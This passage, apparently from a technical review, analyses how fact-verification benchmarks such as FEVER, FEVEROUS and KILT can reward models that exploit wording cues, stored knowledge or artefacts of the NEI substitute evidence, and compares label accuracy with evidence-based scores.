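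This is one reason to be suspicious of near-perfect results. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026), a paper on combining several pieces of evidence, reports a validation accuracy of 99.9% for labelling FEVER claims from Wikipedia evidence. This is label accuracy, not the FEVER score of a full system. A model that read the evidence accurately should score lower, because Thorne and colleagues found wrong labels in 1.8% of the examples they checked. The model probably uses some other clue to the labels, such as a recognisable kind of text attached to NEI claims.

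Retrieval is harder on other datasets than on FEVER. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four datasets of web, scientific and climate claims. Replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised label accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On one dataset, systems had to match informal social media posts to 394,269 scientific abstracts, and no method's top five results included more than 12% of the relevant abstracts. FEVER's writers started from Wikipedia sentences and had to name the subject of the page, so their claims usually contain words that make the evidence easy to find.

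### What the gap between the two scores can show

The gap between label accuracy and FEVER score fell from 21.39 points for the baseline to 2.54 for BEVERS, mainly because retrieval improved.

A system can label a claim correctly without complete annotated evidence. It may have found valid evidence that the annotators missed, found part of an evidence set that made the right label likely, or guessed. The figures in the table can be used to estimate roughly how often the baseline was right in such cases. It lacked complete evidence for 52.13% of the supported and refuted claims, or 34.8% of the whole blind test. It labelled 21.39% of all claims correctly despite lacking complete evidence, so it was right on about 62% of this group (21.39/34.8). On all other claims, where it had complete evidence or needed none, it was right on only 42%.

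The second group includes every NEI claim, which lowers the group's accuracy if the baseline was poor at recognising them. Even so, the baseline got many labels right without complete evidence. A program that chose between SUPPORTED and REFUTED by coin toss would be right on about half of the first group.

Claims that need several sentences show the same problem in a stronger system. Liu and colleagues compared KGAT's results on retrieved and gold evidence for 13,332 supported and refuted development claims, using an older method of sentence selection:

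| Claims | Label accuracy, retrieved evidence | FEVER score, retrieved evidence | FEVER score, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence needed (11,372) | 80.33% | 78.07% | 82.62% |
| Several sentences needed (1,960) | 65.92% | 39.23% | 85.15% |

With gold evidence, KGAT did slightly better on claims that need several sentences than on the rest, so its low score of 39.23% on these claims is mostly a retrieval problem. But its label accuracy on them was 65.92%, which means it labelled more than a quarter of them correctly while lacking part of the annotated evidence. For example, a model given one sentence about Al Jardine's guitar playing may answer SUPPORTED even without evidence that he is American.

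Across both groups, KGAT's average score was 72.4% with retrieved evidence and 83.0% with gold evidence, the sentences annotators had selected. Retrieval accounted for about 10.6 of the 27.6 points it lost. The model lost the other 17 even with gold evidence.

A small gap between label accuracy and FEVER score does not show that a system used its evidence. In the competition, one team that later withdrew had the highest evidence recall, 86.07%, but a label accuracy of 33.33%, which a program would get by giving every claim the same label. If that label was always SUPPORTED or always REFUTED, the expected FEVER score would be about 86.07% of one third, or 28.69%. The team's score was 28.67%.

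This system therefore probably chose labels without using its evidence at all. It still beat the baseline's FEVER score, and its gap of 4.66 points was close to the winner's. A system that guessed labels from the wording of claims would be harder to detect, because its label accuracy would be higher.

### Exchanging saved answers and submitted evidence

A new retrieval method can raise the FEVER score either by improving the model's answers or by supplying evidence that meets the scoring requirements for answers the model already gave. Chen and Li separated these effects in September 2026. They saved a model's answers and submitted evidence under an old and a new evidence source, then scored all four pairings of answers and evidence.

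Let S with two subscripts be the score of one combination. The first subscript is the source that the model had when it answered, and the second is the source of the evidence sent to the scorer, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The total gain G can be divided in two ways:

G = S₁₁ − S₀₀ = (S₀₁ − S₀₀) + (S₁₁ − S₀₁)

G = S₁₁ − S₀₀ = (S₁₁ − S₁₀) + (S₁₀ − S₀₀)

In each line, the first bracket is the gain from changing only the submitted evidence, and the second bracket is the gain from changing only the answers. The first line uses the old answers to calculate the evidence gain, and the second line uses the new answers.

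Chen and Li applied this to FEVEROUS, the related dataset with tables, using 7,890 claims and four trained versions of the transformer DeBERTa. The old and new evidence came from two published retrieval systems, DCUF and UnifEE. The average strict scores were:

| Model answered from | Scored with old evidence | Scored with new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old evidence | 32.41% | 40.33% |
| New evidence | 32.94% | 42.02% |

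The strict score rose by 9.61 points in total. Replacing only the evidence added 7.92 points with the old answers and 9.08 with the new ones. Label accuracy rose by only 1.96 points. Most of the extra credit went to answers that were already correct, so the rise in the strict score overstates how much better the models became at judging claims.

The two estimates differ because a model gets credit for a claim only when its answer is right and its evidence is complete. The new evidence raises the score more when it is combined with answers that the models gave after seeing it. All four models were trained on the old source and never answered NEI, so the gain might divide differently for a model that handled all three labels.

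One FEVEROUS claim about the second album by Mizmaar needs four sentences as evidence. A ranking by word overlap put all four among the submitted sentences, while a neural ranking left one out. Qwen3-8B correctly answered SUPPORTED both times, but it earned credit only when all four sentences were submitted.

Chen and Li made the same comparison on 2,000 FEVER development claims with two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models received up to 256 or 2,048 tokens of evidence, ranked by word overlap or by a neural network. These are their results when the scorer received evidence from the same ranking that the model had seen:

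| Model and evidence limit | Label accuracy, word overlap | FEVER score, word overlap | Label accuracy, neural ranking | FEVER score, neural ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 256 tokens | 57.44% | 45.17% | 60.38% | 48.55% |
| Qwen, 2,048 tokens | 56.78% | 41.70% | 59.38% | 46.73% |
| Llama, 256 tokens | 51.01% | 38.33% | 52.76% | 39.98% |
| Llama, 2,048 tokens | 48.25% | 35.06% | 48.88% | 37.25% |

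Both retrieval and reading held these scores down. With the neural ranking, a model that gave only correct answers would have scored about 70%. For Qwen's best result, the claims divide as follows:

| | Complete evidence, or none needed | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 48.55% | 11.83% |
| Wrong label | 21.55% | 18.07% |

Qwen was right on 69% of the claims in the first column and 40% of those in the second. This gap is consistent with complete evidence helping Qwen, but claims whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier to judge. The two groups also differ because the first column includes the NEI claims.

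Giving the models more text lowered their scores, as it had for the 2018 baseline. But for Qwen, the gain from submitting better-ranked evidence while keeping the answers fixed rose from 1.87 to 3.04 points with the higher text limit. Chen and Li traced this rise to 109 claims for which the neural ranking supplied complete evidence and the word-overlap ranking did not. Qwen answered 38.72% of these correctly with the shorter word-overlap text and 59.54% with the longer text, which may have included the decisive sentence outside the five that count for the score. More of its answers were already correct, so more could earn credit once Chen and Li replaced the submitted sentences. The gain with fixed answers therefore depends on how good those answers are as well as on the new evidence.

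These scores are far below those of BEVERS, but language models can do better. Llama and Qwen are both small models by the standards of 2026, and neither was trained on FEVER. They had to answer in at most 16 tokens, and Qwen ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. About 5% of Llama's responses on FEVER did not match any permitted answer, so they counted as wrong. The reader in BEVERS is smaller, with about 900 million parameters, but DeHaven and Scott trained it on FEVER's labels and gave it better evidence.

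Swapping answers and evidence shows how much each contributes to a gain in score, but not why a model chose an answer. A model that guessed every label from the claim alone would give the same answers with both evidence sources, and the method would correctly attribute the entire gain to the submitted evidence.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues looked for the causes of individual errors. They checked 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. For each claim, they recorded whether the annotated evidence was in the collection, whether the search found it, whether it was among the passages given to the model, and what happened to the model's verdict afterwards.

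The same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged every claim, using at most eight passages. A program then checked each reply against validation rules and changed any verdict that broke a rule to NEI. For example, a verdict of SUPPORTED or REFUTED had to match the model's own assessment of at least one passage.

One error concerns the claim, mentioned earlier, that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring workers' contributions. Pavlíček and colleagues trace it through these steps:

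1. The search found the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
2. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting evidence.
3. In the field for the final verdict, the model nevertheless wrote "supported".
4. The validation program found no passage marked as supporting, so it changed the verdict to NEI.

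The final label was wrong even though the evidence was complete and the written reasoning was right. Validation did not cause the error, because the earlier label, "supported", was also wrong. Validation detected the contradiction but could only change the label to "not enough info" (NEI). Taking the verdict from the model's assessment of the sentence would have given the correct label.

In the small collections, which held only evidence selected by annotators, the standard system wrongly answered NEI on 34 supported or refuted claims across the three datasets. The model had complete annotated evidence for 33 of them. The model itself answered NEI in 15 of those 33 cases, and the validation program set the answer to NEI in the other 18.

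Four such errors were on FEVER claims, and the model had complete evidence for all of them. Two were the model's own choice, including the science-fiction film case described earlier. The third was the Labor Day claim. In the fourth, the model correctly answered SUPPORTED from two passages but marked each as only partial support, so the program rejected the verdict. On four other FEVER claims, the model confused SUPPORTED with REFUTED despite having complete evidence. Missing evidence caused only one error on a supported or refuted FEVER claim.

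Validation had little overall effect on FEVER, changing four verdicts and raising the number of correct answers from 80 to 81. On AVeriTeC it reduced the number from 71 to 65, partly because of a rule that required extra proof for claims about what someone had said. The rule was triggered by reporting verbs, and it treated "states" as one in a claim about revenue that "goes to states".

Pavlíček and colleagues found similar problems in other models. They gave fixed sets of passages to ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Label accuracy on the 100 FEVER claims ranged from 72% to 85%, and eight of the models sometimes gave verdicts that contradicted their own assessments of the passages.

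With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points depending on the dataset, including a drop from 81% to 62% on FEVER. A second run with identical inputs gave 66%, so differences of a few points mean little here. On 216 further FEVER claims the researchers had not used during development, accuracy was 63.4%. More elaborate searching did not clearly help. An agent that chose its own searches reached 65.3% on those claims but used 8.6 model calls per claim instead of about one.

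As the previous section showed, nearly all of the fall was on NEI claims, whose labels are the least reliable. When the search covered all of Wikipedia, the model received complete annotated evidence for 54 of the 66 supported and refuted claims, down from 65, but it judged almost as many of those 66 claims correctly as before. The FEVER results therefore don't support blaming the fall on missing evidence.

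Searching by word overlap alone found complete evidence for only 43 of the 66 claims, yet overall accuracy was 66%, no lower than with the better search. The model must have labelled many claims correctly without the sentences that the annotators considered necessary. It may have used other sentences that were just as good, or it may not have needed evidence at all.

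## What the claim alone gives away

To test how much of FEVER a model can solve without evidence, researchers can train a claim-only classifier, which learns only from claims and their labels and then predicts the labels of new claims. If the claims held no hint of their labels, the classifier could do no better than chance, which is 33.3% on the balanced development set.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained three claim-only classifiers on FEVER and compared them with two systems that read retrieved evidence:

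| Model | Input | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | Nothing | 33.3% |
| Reader of the original baseline | Claim and evidence | 52.1% |
| InferSent with random word vectors | Claim | 54.1% |
| InferSent with GloVe word vectors | Claim | 57.3% |
| BERT | Claim | 61.7% |
| NSMN, winner of the 2018 competition | Claim and evidence | 69.7% |

All three claim-only classifiers beat the original reader, and BERT came within 8 points of NSMN, the competition winner. That gap probably understates how much evidence can help, because NSMN is an older kind of network than BERT and had to rely on its own retrieval, which found complete evidence for only 71% of the supported and refuted claims in the blind test.

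### Wording or knowledge

A classifier can predict the label from the claim alone. It can use the wording, such as "incapable of" in the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers, or background knowledge, such as where Kauai is.

Schuster and colleagues tried to separate the two with InferSent, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and classifies the sentence from that. The network takes a vector for each word as input, and they compared GloVe vectors with random ones. GloVe vectors come from counting which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so they carry some knowledge of the world. For example, the vector for a city tends to resemble those for other places in the same country. Random vectors only distinguish one word from another, so a network that uses them has to learn everything else from FEVER's training claims.

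The version with random vectors still scored 20.8 points above chance, and GloVe vectors added only 3.2 more. Schuster and colleagues concluded that world knowledge was probably not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeeded.

That conclusion seems right for InferSent, but the experiment has limits. The training claims state facts, so even the random version could have picked up some knowledge from them, although that knowledge is less useful on new claims because FEVER is split by page. The gain from GloVe may also not come entirely from knowledge. GloVe gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways, which could help a network that has learned about "unable" to handle "incapable".

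The larger problem is that GloVe vectors contain very little knowledge compared with a language model. BERT was trained on Wikipedia before it was given any FEVER claims, so Schuster and colleagues did not use it for this test. BERT scored 4.4 points more than InferSent with GloVe, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from remembered facts and how much from a better grasp of English.

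### The phrases that predict a label

To find the wording responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked the two-word phrases in the training claims by local mutual information, or LMI. For a phrase w and a label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that are in claims with label l, and p(l) is that label's overall share. The logarithm is zero when the phrase does not help predict the label, and it grows as the phrase becomes more typical of claims with that label. The factor p(w, l) is the number of times the phrase occurs in claims with label l, divided by the total number of phrase occurrences in the training claims, so it favours common phrases.

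The top phrase for REFUTED is "did not". Refuted claims contain 83% of its occurrences but make up only 20.5% of the training set. The ratio of these figures is about 4.05, and dividing the published LMI of 0.001478 by its natural logarithm, 1.40, gives a p(w, l) of about 0.00106. This means that about one two-word phrase in 950 is a "did not" in a refuted claim. With roughly eight two-word phrases per claim, that is on the order of a thousand claims.

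A phrase that occurs just once, in a refuted claim, has a p(l | w) of 1. But its LMI is about a thousandth of the value for "did not", because LMI gives less weight to rare phrases, which can't help a model much.

A cue helps on the development set only if it also predicts the label there. The raw shares are hard to compare because refuted claims make up 33.3% of the development set but only 20.5% of the training set. A phrase that is equally informative in both should therefore have a higher REFUTED share in the development set. To estimate that share, one can convert the training share to odds and multiply by 1.94, the factor by which the overall odds of REFUTED increase from training to development. For "did not", the training odds are 0.83/0.17, or 4.88. Multiplying by 1.94 gives 9.5, which corresponds to an expected development share of 0.90.

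The table gives this estimate for the top ten REFUTED phrases and for selected phrases from the other labels. The estimate is approximate because it treats the two remaining labels as one group.

| Phrase | Label | Share in training | Expected in development | Found in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | REFUTED | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| yet to | REFUTED | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| does not | REFUTED | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
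| refused to | REFUTED | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| failed to | REFUTED | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| only ever | REFUTED | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| incapable (of) being | REFUTED | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| to be | REFUTED | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| unable to | REFUTED | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| not have | REFUTED | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| united states | SUPPORTED | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| (at) least one | SUPPORTED | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
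| person who | SUPPORTED | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| starred (in a) movie | SUPPORTED | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| worked with | NEI | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| award winning | NEI | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| finished college | NEI | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Eight of the ten REFUTED phrases predict the label about as well on new claims as in training, or better. Most negate a sentence, several of them without "not". Schuster and colleagues attribute them to how annotators altered claims.

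The SUPPORTED phrases are less reliable. "United states" leads the list mainly because it is common. Supported claims contain 64% of its occurrences, but they also make up 55% of all training claims. "At least one" is a better cue, and a writer might use it to make a claim more general.

The NEI phrases are the weakest cues. Three of the top ten in training are the names Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice. None of these names occurs in the development claims, so learning to associate them with NEI would not help a model there. Dividing FEVER by page therefore does remove some cues.

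Schuster and colleagues also counted the development claims that contain at least one of the top 1,000 training phrases for their own label. These made up 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NEI claims. Of the claims with a REFUTED phrase, 59.5% were refuted.

A simple program could answer REFUTED whenever a claim contains one of the 1,000 REFUTED phrases, and SUPPORTED otherwise. About 3,840 of the 19,998 development claims contain such a phrase, and the program would be right on about 2,290 of them. If the rest are split evenly between the other two labels, it would also be right on about 5,890 supported claims. Its accuracy would be 41%, almost 8 points above chance, using only a list of phrases. BERT's other 21 points presumably come from combining cues, from rarer phrases and from knowledge.

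### How FEVEROUS compares

*FEVEROUS*, built by a team that includes several of FEVER's creators, was designed with these results in mind to avoid the same problem. During annotation, the team measured whether particular words in the claims went with particular verdicts and found no strong association. They then trained a claim-only BERT, which scored 58%.

Given only the claim, BERT scored about 58% on FEVEROUS and 61.7% on FEVER, but the claim helped it much less on FEVEROUS. Because 56% of FEVEROUS claims are supported, a program that always answers SUPPORTED would score only about 2 points lower than BERT. On FEVER, BERT beat the same kind of baseline by 28.4 points.

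The room for improvement also differs, which the following measure takes into account:

share of the possible gain = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate)

The majority rate is the accuracy from always giving the most common label. A classifier that sees only the claim closes 43% of the gap between the majority rate and perfect accuracy on FEVER, and about 5% on FEVEROUS. On FEVER, it performs as if it knew the labels of 43% of the claims and guessed the rest at random.

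Accuracy can still miss cues when the labels are as unequal as they are in FEVEROUS, where only 5% of claims are NEI. A phrase that raised the chance of NEI from 5% to 30% would be a strong cue, but SUPPORTED could easily remain the best guess, in which case accuracy would not change. The claim-only result therefore shows that guessing from wording improves accuracy little on FEVEROUS, but it doesn't show that the wording holds no information about the label.

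The verdict also remained somewhat associated with how annotators wrote the claim. Claims that annotators had altered were refuted more often than others, probably because of negations and substitutions. The team did not publish which claims had been altered.

### Adding a retriever to a claim-only classifier

A defender of FEVER could reply that label accuracy was never the main measure. The FEVER score requires evidence for supported and refuted claims, which a claim-only classifier doesn't provide, so the classifier alone would get credit only for correct NEI answers. If BERT's 61.7% accuracy were the same for all three labels, its FEVER score would be a third of that, or 20.6%.

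But nothing stops a developer from adding a retriever. The classifier picks the label from the claim, a separate program finds five sentences, and the developer submits both. Suppose that:

- the classifier is right on 61.7% of the claims with each label
- the retriever finds complete evidence for 90% of the supported and refuted claims
- the classifier is right equally often whether or not the retriever succeeds.

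The classifier then needs evidence for two thirds of the claims, and the expected score is:

FEVER score = 0.617 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.90) = 0.617 × 0.933 = 57.6%

The score depends mainly on the classifier's accuracy and the 90% figure for complete evidence. Complete evidence is missing for 10% of two thirds of the claims, or 6.7% of the total. The score would fall from 61.7% to 55.0% if the classifier labeled all of those claims correctly, and would stay at 61.7% if it labeled them all incorrectly.

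Athene's 2018 system came close to having a retriever this good, with an evidence recall of 85.19%. At that recall, the same calculation gives 55.6%, which is twice the baseline's blind-test score of 27.45% but below the winner's 64.21%. The reply is therefore wrong about the systems of 2018, because a program that never compared a claim with its evidence could have matched or beaten many of them.

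It is more convincing for later systems. The FEVER score can't exceed the label accuracy, however good the retriever is, so a classifier with 61.7% label accuracy could not reach BEVERS's score of 77.70%.

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) reports figures for a similar test with actual retrievers. The benchmark combines eleven datasets, including a version of FEVER without the NEI claims, where chance is around 50%. A system gets credit in the joint score only if its label is right and it ranks a complete set of evidence pages at the top. DPR is a neural retriever, BART and T5 are transformers that generate text, and RAG trains a retriever like DPR together with BART.

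| System | Reads retrieved text | Label accuracy | Evidence pages ranked first | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | No | 76.30% | – | 0% |
| BART | No | 78.93% | – | 0% |
| BART with DPR | Yes | 86.74% | 55.33% | 47.68% |
| RAG | Yes | 86.31% | 61.94% | 53.45% |
| BERT with DPR | Yes | 69.68% | 72.93% | 58.58% |

BERT with DPR had the best joint score because its evidence was better, but it labelled fewer claims correctly than either of the models that saw no evidence.

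Petroni and colleagues also trained a version of DPR on several tasks at once, and it scored 74.48% for page ranking on FEVER. If a developer combined its pages with the labels from claim-only BART, the expected joint score would be 0.7893 × 0.7448, or 58.8%, about the same as the best system in the table. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence submitted with a prediction could come from a different system, and that this would be hard to detect.

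This calculation again assumes that correct labels and correct pages occur independently. That assumption closely fits two of the real systems. Multiplying RAG's label accuracy by its page-ranking score gives 53.46%, and its actual joint score was 53.45%. For BART with DPR, the product is 47.99% and the actual score was 47.68%. The assumption fits BERT with DPR less well, since its joint score was almost 8 points higher than the product. It is also unsafe for estimating how a score changes. In one of Chen and Li's comparisons on FEVER, longer inputs raised the gain from better evidence by 1.17 points, while a similar calculation from average rates predicted a rise of 0.11.

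RAG was right on about 86% of claims, whether or not its top-ranked pages matched the annotated ones. In some of the mismatches, the right page may have been further down the list of five passages that RAG reads, or RAG may have found good evidence that the annotators missed. But BART was right on almost 79% of claims when given only the claim, so RAG may not have needed the right page for many of them. Retrieved text still helped on some claims, since RAG scored over 7 points higher than BART alone.

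### Knowledge stored in language models

Petroni and colleagues describe BART and T5 as models that store knowledge in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models' claim-only scores on FEVER could come from that knowledge, but both models also trained on FEVER's labels, so they could have learned cues in the claims that predict the labels.

BART's results on other tasks suggest that cues in the claims helped it on FEVER. Without retrieval, it correctly answered 21.75% of the questions in Natural Questions, about half of the 41.27% it answered with DPR. On another set of trivia questions, the figures were 32.39% and 58.55%. On FEVER, it kept 79% of its lead over chance without retrieval. Some of this difference is expected, because judging a statement is easier than producing an answer. But BART knew so few of the answers to factual questions that knowledge alone seems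 unlikely to explain its FEVER result without retrieval.

Large language models are different, since they can label claims without training on a dataset's labels. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five of them claims from three datasets related to FEVER and asked whether each claim was supported or refuted. NEI was not an option. The models saw the claim alone, and then the claim with gold evidence:

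| Model | HOVER | FEVEROUS | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 61% | 62% → 76% | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 63% | 62% → 82% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% → 63% | 61% → 81% | 79% → 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% → 65% | 64% → 82% | 82% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 63% | 62% → 82% | 83% → 84% |

The most useful results are those on FEVEROUS, where a classifier trained on the claims had gained almost nothing from their wording. The models still scored 11 to 14 points above chance on a sample with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, most likely because they knew some of the facts. A model can therefore predict labels better than chance without evidence, even when the wording of the claims gives almost no cues.

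The ClimateFEVER figures are less impressive than they look. Judging from the models' success rates on each label, roughly 70% to 75% of the claims have the same label. A program that always gave that label would do about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The best model gains about 10 points from reading the claim.

Without evidence, the models also tended to reject claims they could not confirm. Llama-3.1-70B recognised 91% of the refuted FEVEROUS claims but only 34% of the supported ones. If it had been allowed to answer NEI, it might have done so for many of these claims. Its accuracy on FEVER's three labels would then depend heavily on the instructions.

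Chen and Li's small test on FEVER shows how much instructions matter. When the evidence was removed and the prompts asked for grounded answers, Qwen3-8B always answered NEI. Llama-3.1-8B gave either NEI or an invalid reply in all but one case, and its accuracy was 24.2%, below chance for three balanced labels. Chen and Li point out that this does not measure the models' factual knowledge. A model that abstains when asked to rely on evidence might still have stored facts about Barack Obama, and those facts could influence its answer once the prompt contains text that looks like evidence.

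*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) provides more direct evidence that models remember the material behind FEVER. It examines a search method in which a language model writes a passage about the claim, and the system then looks for real text that resembles it. The model's passage already contained some or all of the gold evidence more often on FEVER, which draws on popular Wikipedia pages, than on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, or on AVeriTeC, which is more recent.

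FEVER's claims and labels have also been public since 2018, so a recent model may have been trained on them. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the datasets they used and note that it is hard to measure. A language model's high claim-only score could therefore reflect cues in the claims, knowledge of the facts or memorised labels.

Stored knowledge is likely to matter more as models improve. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compares methods on nine other datasets. It measures, from 0 to 100, how well a model's scores separate true claims from false ones. Phi-4-mini, a small model, averaged 69.1 from the claim alone and 76.5 with retrieved text. GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, averaged 84.0 from the claim alone, with results ranging from 62.8 on multilingual claims to 99.5 on simple statements about cities.

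Knowledge helps less when a claim combines several facts. *GraphCheck* (2025) reports that a language model asked directly for a verdict, without retrieval, scored between 49 and 52 on HOVER, whose claims take two to four steps to check. Random guessing would score about 50. Most FEVER claims state a single fact, so they are closer to the statements about cities.

### Why a claim-only score does not show what a reader does

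A high claim-only score shows that many FEVER labels can be predicted without the evidence, but not that a model given the evidence fails to use it. A claim-only classifier can only use cues in the claim, while a model trained on both texts may give those cues little weight because the evidence predicts the label more reliably.

When a refuted claim contains "did not" and the evidence plainly contradicts it, a model that has learned to associate the phrase with REFUTED gives the same answer as a model that compares the claim with the evidence. For most claims with a reliable cue, the cue and the evidence indicate the same label, so overall accuracy can't distinguish the two models.

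Shao found both a strong claim-only signal and real use of evidence in SNLI, an older dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A transformer that saw only the sentence to be judged was right 59.75% of the time, nearly the same as the claim-only BERT on FEVER. But when the same kind of transformer received both sentences, swapping the other sentence at random cut its accuracy by 26 points, so it evidently did not rely only on cues in the sentence to be judged.

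A claim-only classifier can also outperform models that are given evidence because the evidence is bad. On ClimateCheck, which matches social media posts with scientific abstracts, Usmanova and colleagues found that a claim-only transformer reached 61.8% and beat language models that were given retrieved text. Adding that text made the language models less accurate, so they were clearly responding to it.

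BEVERS labels about 80% of FEVER claims correctly, and the claim-only BERT 61.7%. If those rates hold on the same claims, BEVERS is right and BERT is wrong on at least 18% of them. The obvious explanation is that BEVERS reads the evidence, though a larger claim-only model with more stored knowledge might also label some of these claims correctly.

Among the remaining claims, the informative ones are those whose wording suggests the wrong label. About 10% of the occurrences of "did not" in the development set are in claims that are not refuted. A model can label these claims correctly by checking the evidence, but not by relying on the phrase. Such claims are too rare to affect the overall score much, so Schuster and colleagues wrote new claims and evidence in which the wording gives no help, and re-weighted the training claims so that the cues would no longer help predict the label.

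## How evidence for the third label is simulated

Evidence text can also reveal a claim's label. The risk is greatest for NEI claims, which have no gold evidence, so researchers have to supply other text for them. If that text differs from gold evidence in an obvious way, a model can use the difference to recognise NEI claims without learning to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

A full pipeline has this problem only in training, since at test time its search returns sentences for every claim regardless of the label. With gold evidence, the problem affects testing too, because the label determines where the text comes from: supported and refuted claims come with the annotators' sentences, and NEI claims come with text the researcher chose. Even a claim that the annotators wrongly labelled NEI gets the NEI kind of text, so a model that detects this text will match the annotators' label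 even when it is wrong. This could help explain the 99.9% accuracy in *I Know What I Don't Know*.

Some researchers avoid having to choose substitute evidence for NEI claims. KILT leaves these claims out, and the FEVEROUS annotators recorded evidence for their own NEI claims. Chen and Li used language models that had not been trained on FEVER and gave them retrieved sentences for every claim.

### Four kinds of substitute text

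The table shows the main options for the NEI claim "Harold Ramis was a veteran", with the shortcut that each could teach.

| Substitute | Example for this claim | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field or fixed marker | Nothing, or a phrase that is the same for every NEI claim | Answer NEI when the marker appears or the text is very short |
| Random sentence | A sentence about the Peloponnesian War | Answer NEI when the claim and the evidence have no names in common |
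| Sentence from the nearest page | Any sentence from the page most similar to the claim, probably Ramis's own | Answer NEI when the subject matches but few other words do |
| Near miss from a search | The opening sentence of his page, which calls him an actor, director, writer and comedian | Answer NEI when the text looks like search results and not like an annotator's choice |

Near misses, the sentences a search returns for a claim, are the closest match to what the verification model receives in a full pipeline. But a good search may return a sentence that supports or refutes the claim, which a random sentence hardly ever does. The annotators missed a lot of evidence, so some claims labelled NotEnoughInfo (NEI) will be paired with sentences that contradict that label.

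### Random sentences and nearest-page sentences

Thorne and colleagues compared two of these options when they built the original baseline. In one version of the training data, they paired each NEI claim with a random sentence from Wikipedia. In the other, they used a sentence from the page that their search ranked first. On each version, they trained the decomposable attention model described earlier and a small neural network that used only word counts and one measure of similarity between the claim and the evidence.

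| Reader | Text for NEI claims | Label accuracy, gold evidence | Label accuracy, full pipeline | FEVER score, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | Random sentence | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Decomposable attention | Nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |
| Word-count network | Random sentence | 73.81% | 40.63% | 19.42% |
| Word-count network | Nearest page | 65.13% | 41.86% | 19.04% |

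Training on random sentences appears to produce the better model when it is tested with gold evidence. But the NEI claims in the development set also need substitute text, so the 88.00% comes from an easier test. Another experiment suggests that the model may have learned little. When Thorne and colleagues supplied whole gold pages instead of gold sentences, the attention model trained on random sentences labelled nearly all NEI claims correctly, yet its overall accuracy was only 69.05%. NEI claims make up a third of the set, so the model was right on only about 54% of the supported and refuted claims, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between those two labels.

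The attention model does better in the full pipeline with nearest-page training. The search usually returns sentences about the right subject, even for NEI claims. A model trained on NEI claims paired only with unrelated text learns to associate sentences about the right subject with the other two labels. Thorne and colleagues found this pattern in the errors of the model, which had labelled many NEI claims SUPPORTED or REFUTED.

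The attention model's FEVER score was 9.04 points higher when it was trained on nearest-page sentences than on random sentences, but its label accuracy was only 1.72 points higher. The gaps differ because correct NEI answers count towards the FEVER score without evidence, while correct answers on supported and refuted claims need complete evidence, which the search found for only 44.22% of those claims. The model trained on random sentences got fewer NEI claims right and made up for most of that loss on supported and refuted claims, where many correct answers did not count. It labelled 26.84% of all claims correctly without those answers counting towards its score, compared with 19.52% for the model trained on nearest-page sentences.

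Training the word-count network on sentences from the nearest page did not raise its FEVER score, so more realistic training text seems to help only models that can use it.

Sentences can be on topic and still be a poor match for what the reader will see later. Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*, describe the system that won the 2018 competition. Its reader trained on gold evidence for supported and refuted claims. For each NEI claim, it trained on three to five sentences drawn at random from those that the system's own neural sentence selector had picked. The researchers then retrained the reader with NEI sentences that TF-IDF had selected, and measured the effect with F1, which combines two rates:

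F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For NEI, precision is the share of the reader's NEI answers that are correct, and recall is the share of NEI claims that the reader labels NEI.

| Source of the NEI training sentences | FEVER score | Label accuracy | F1, SUPPORTED | F1, REFUTED | F1, NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own selector | 66.14% | 69.60% | 75.7 | 69.4 | 63.3 |
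| TF-IDF | 62.48% | 67.23% | 72.6 | 70.4 | 56.3 |

At test time, both readers received sentences from the neural selector. The mismatch in the second row lowered the FEVER score on the development set by 3.66 points, more than the 2.63 points between first and third place in the competition.

### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

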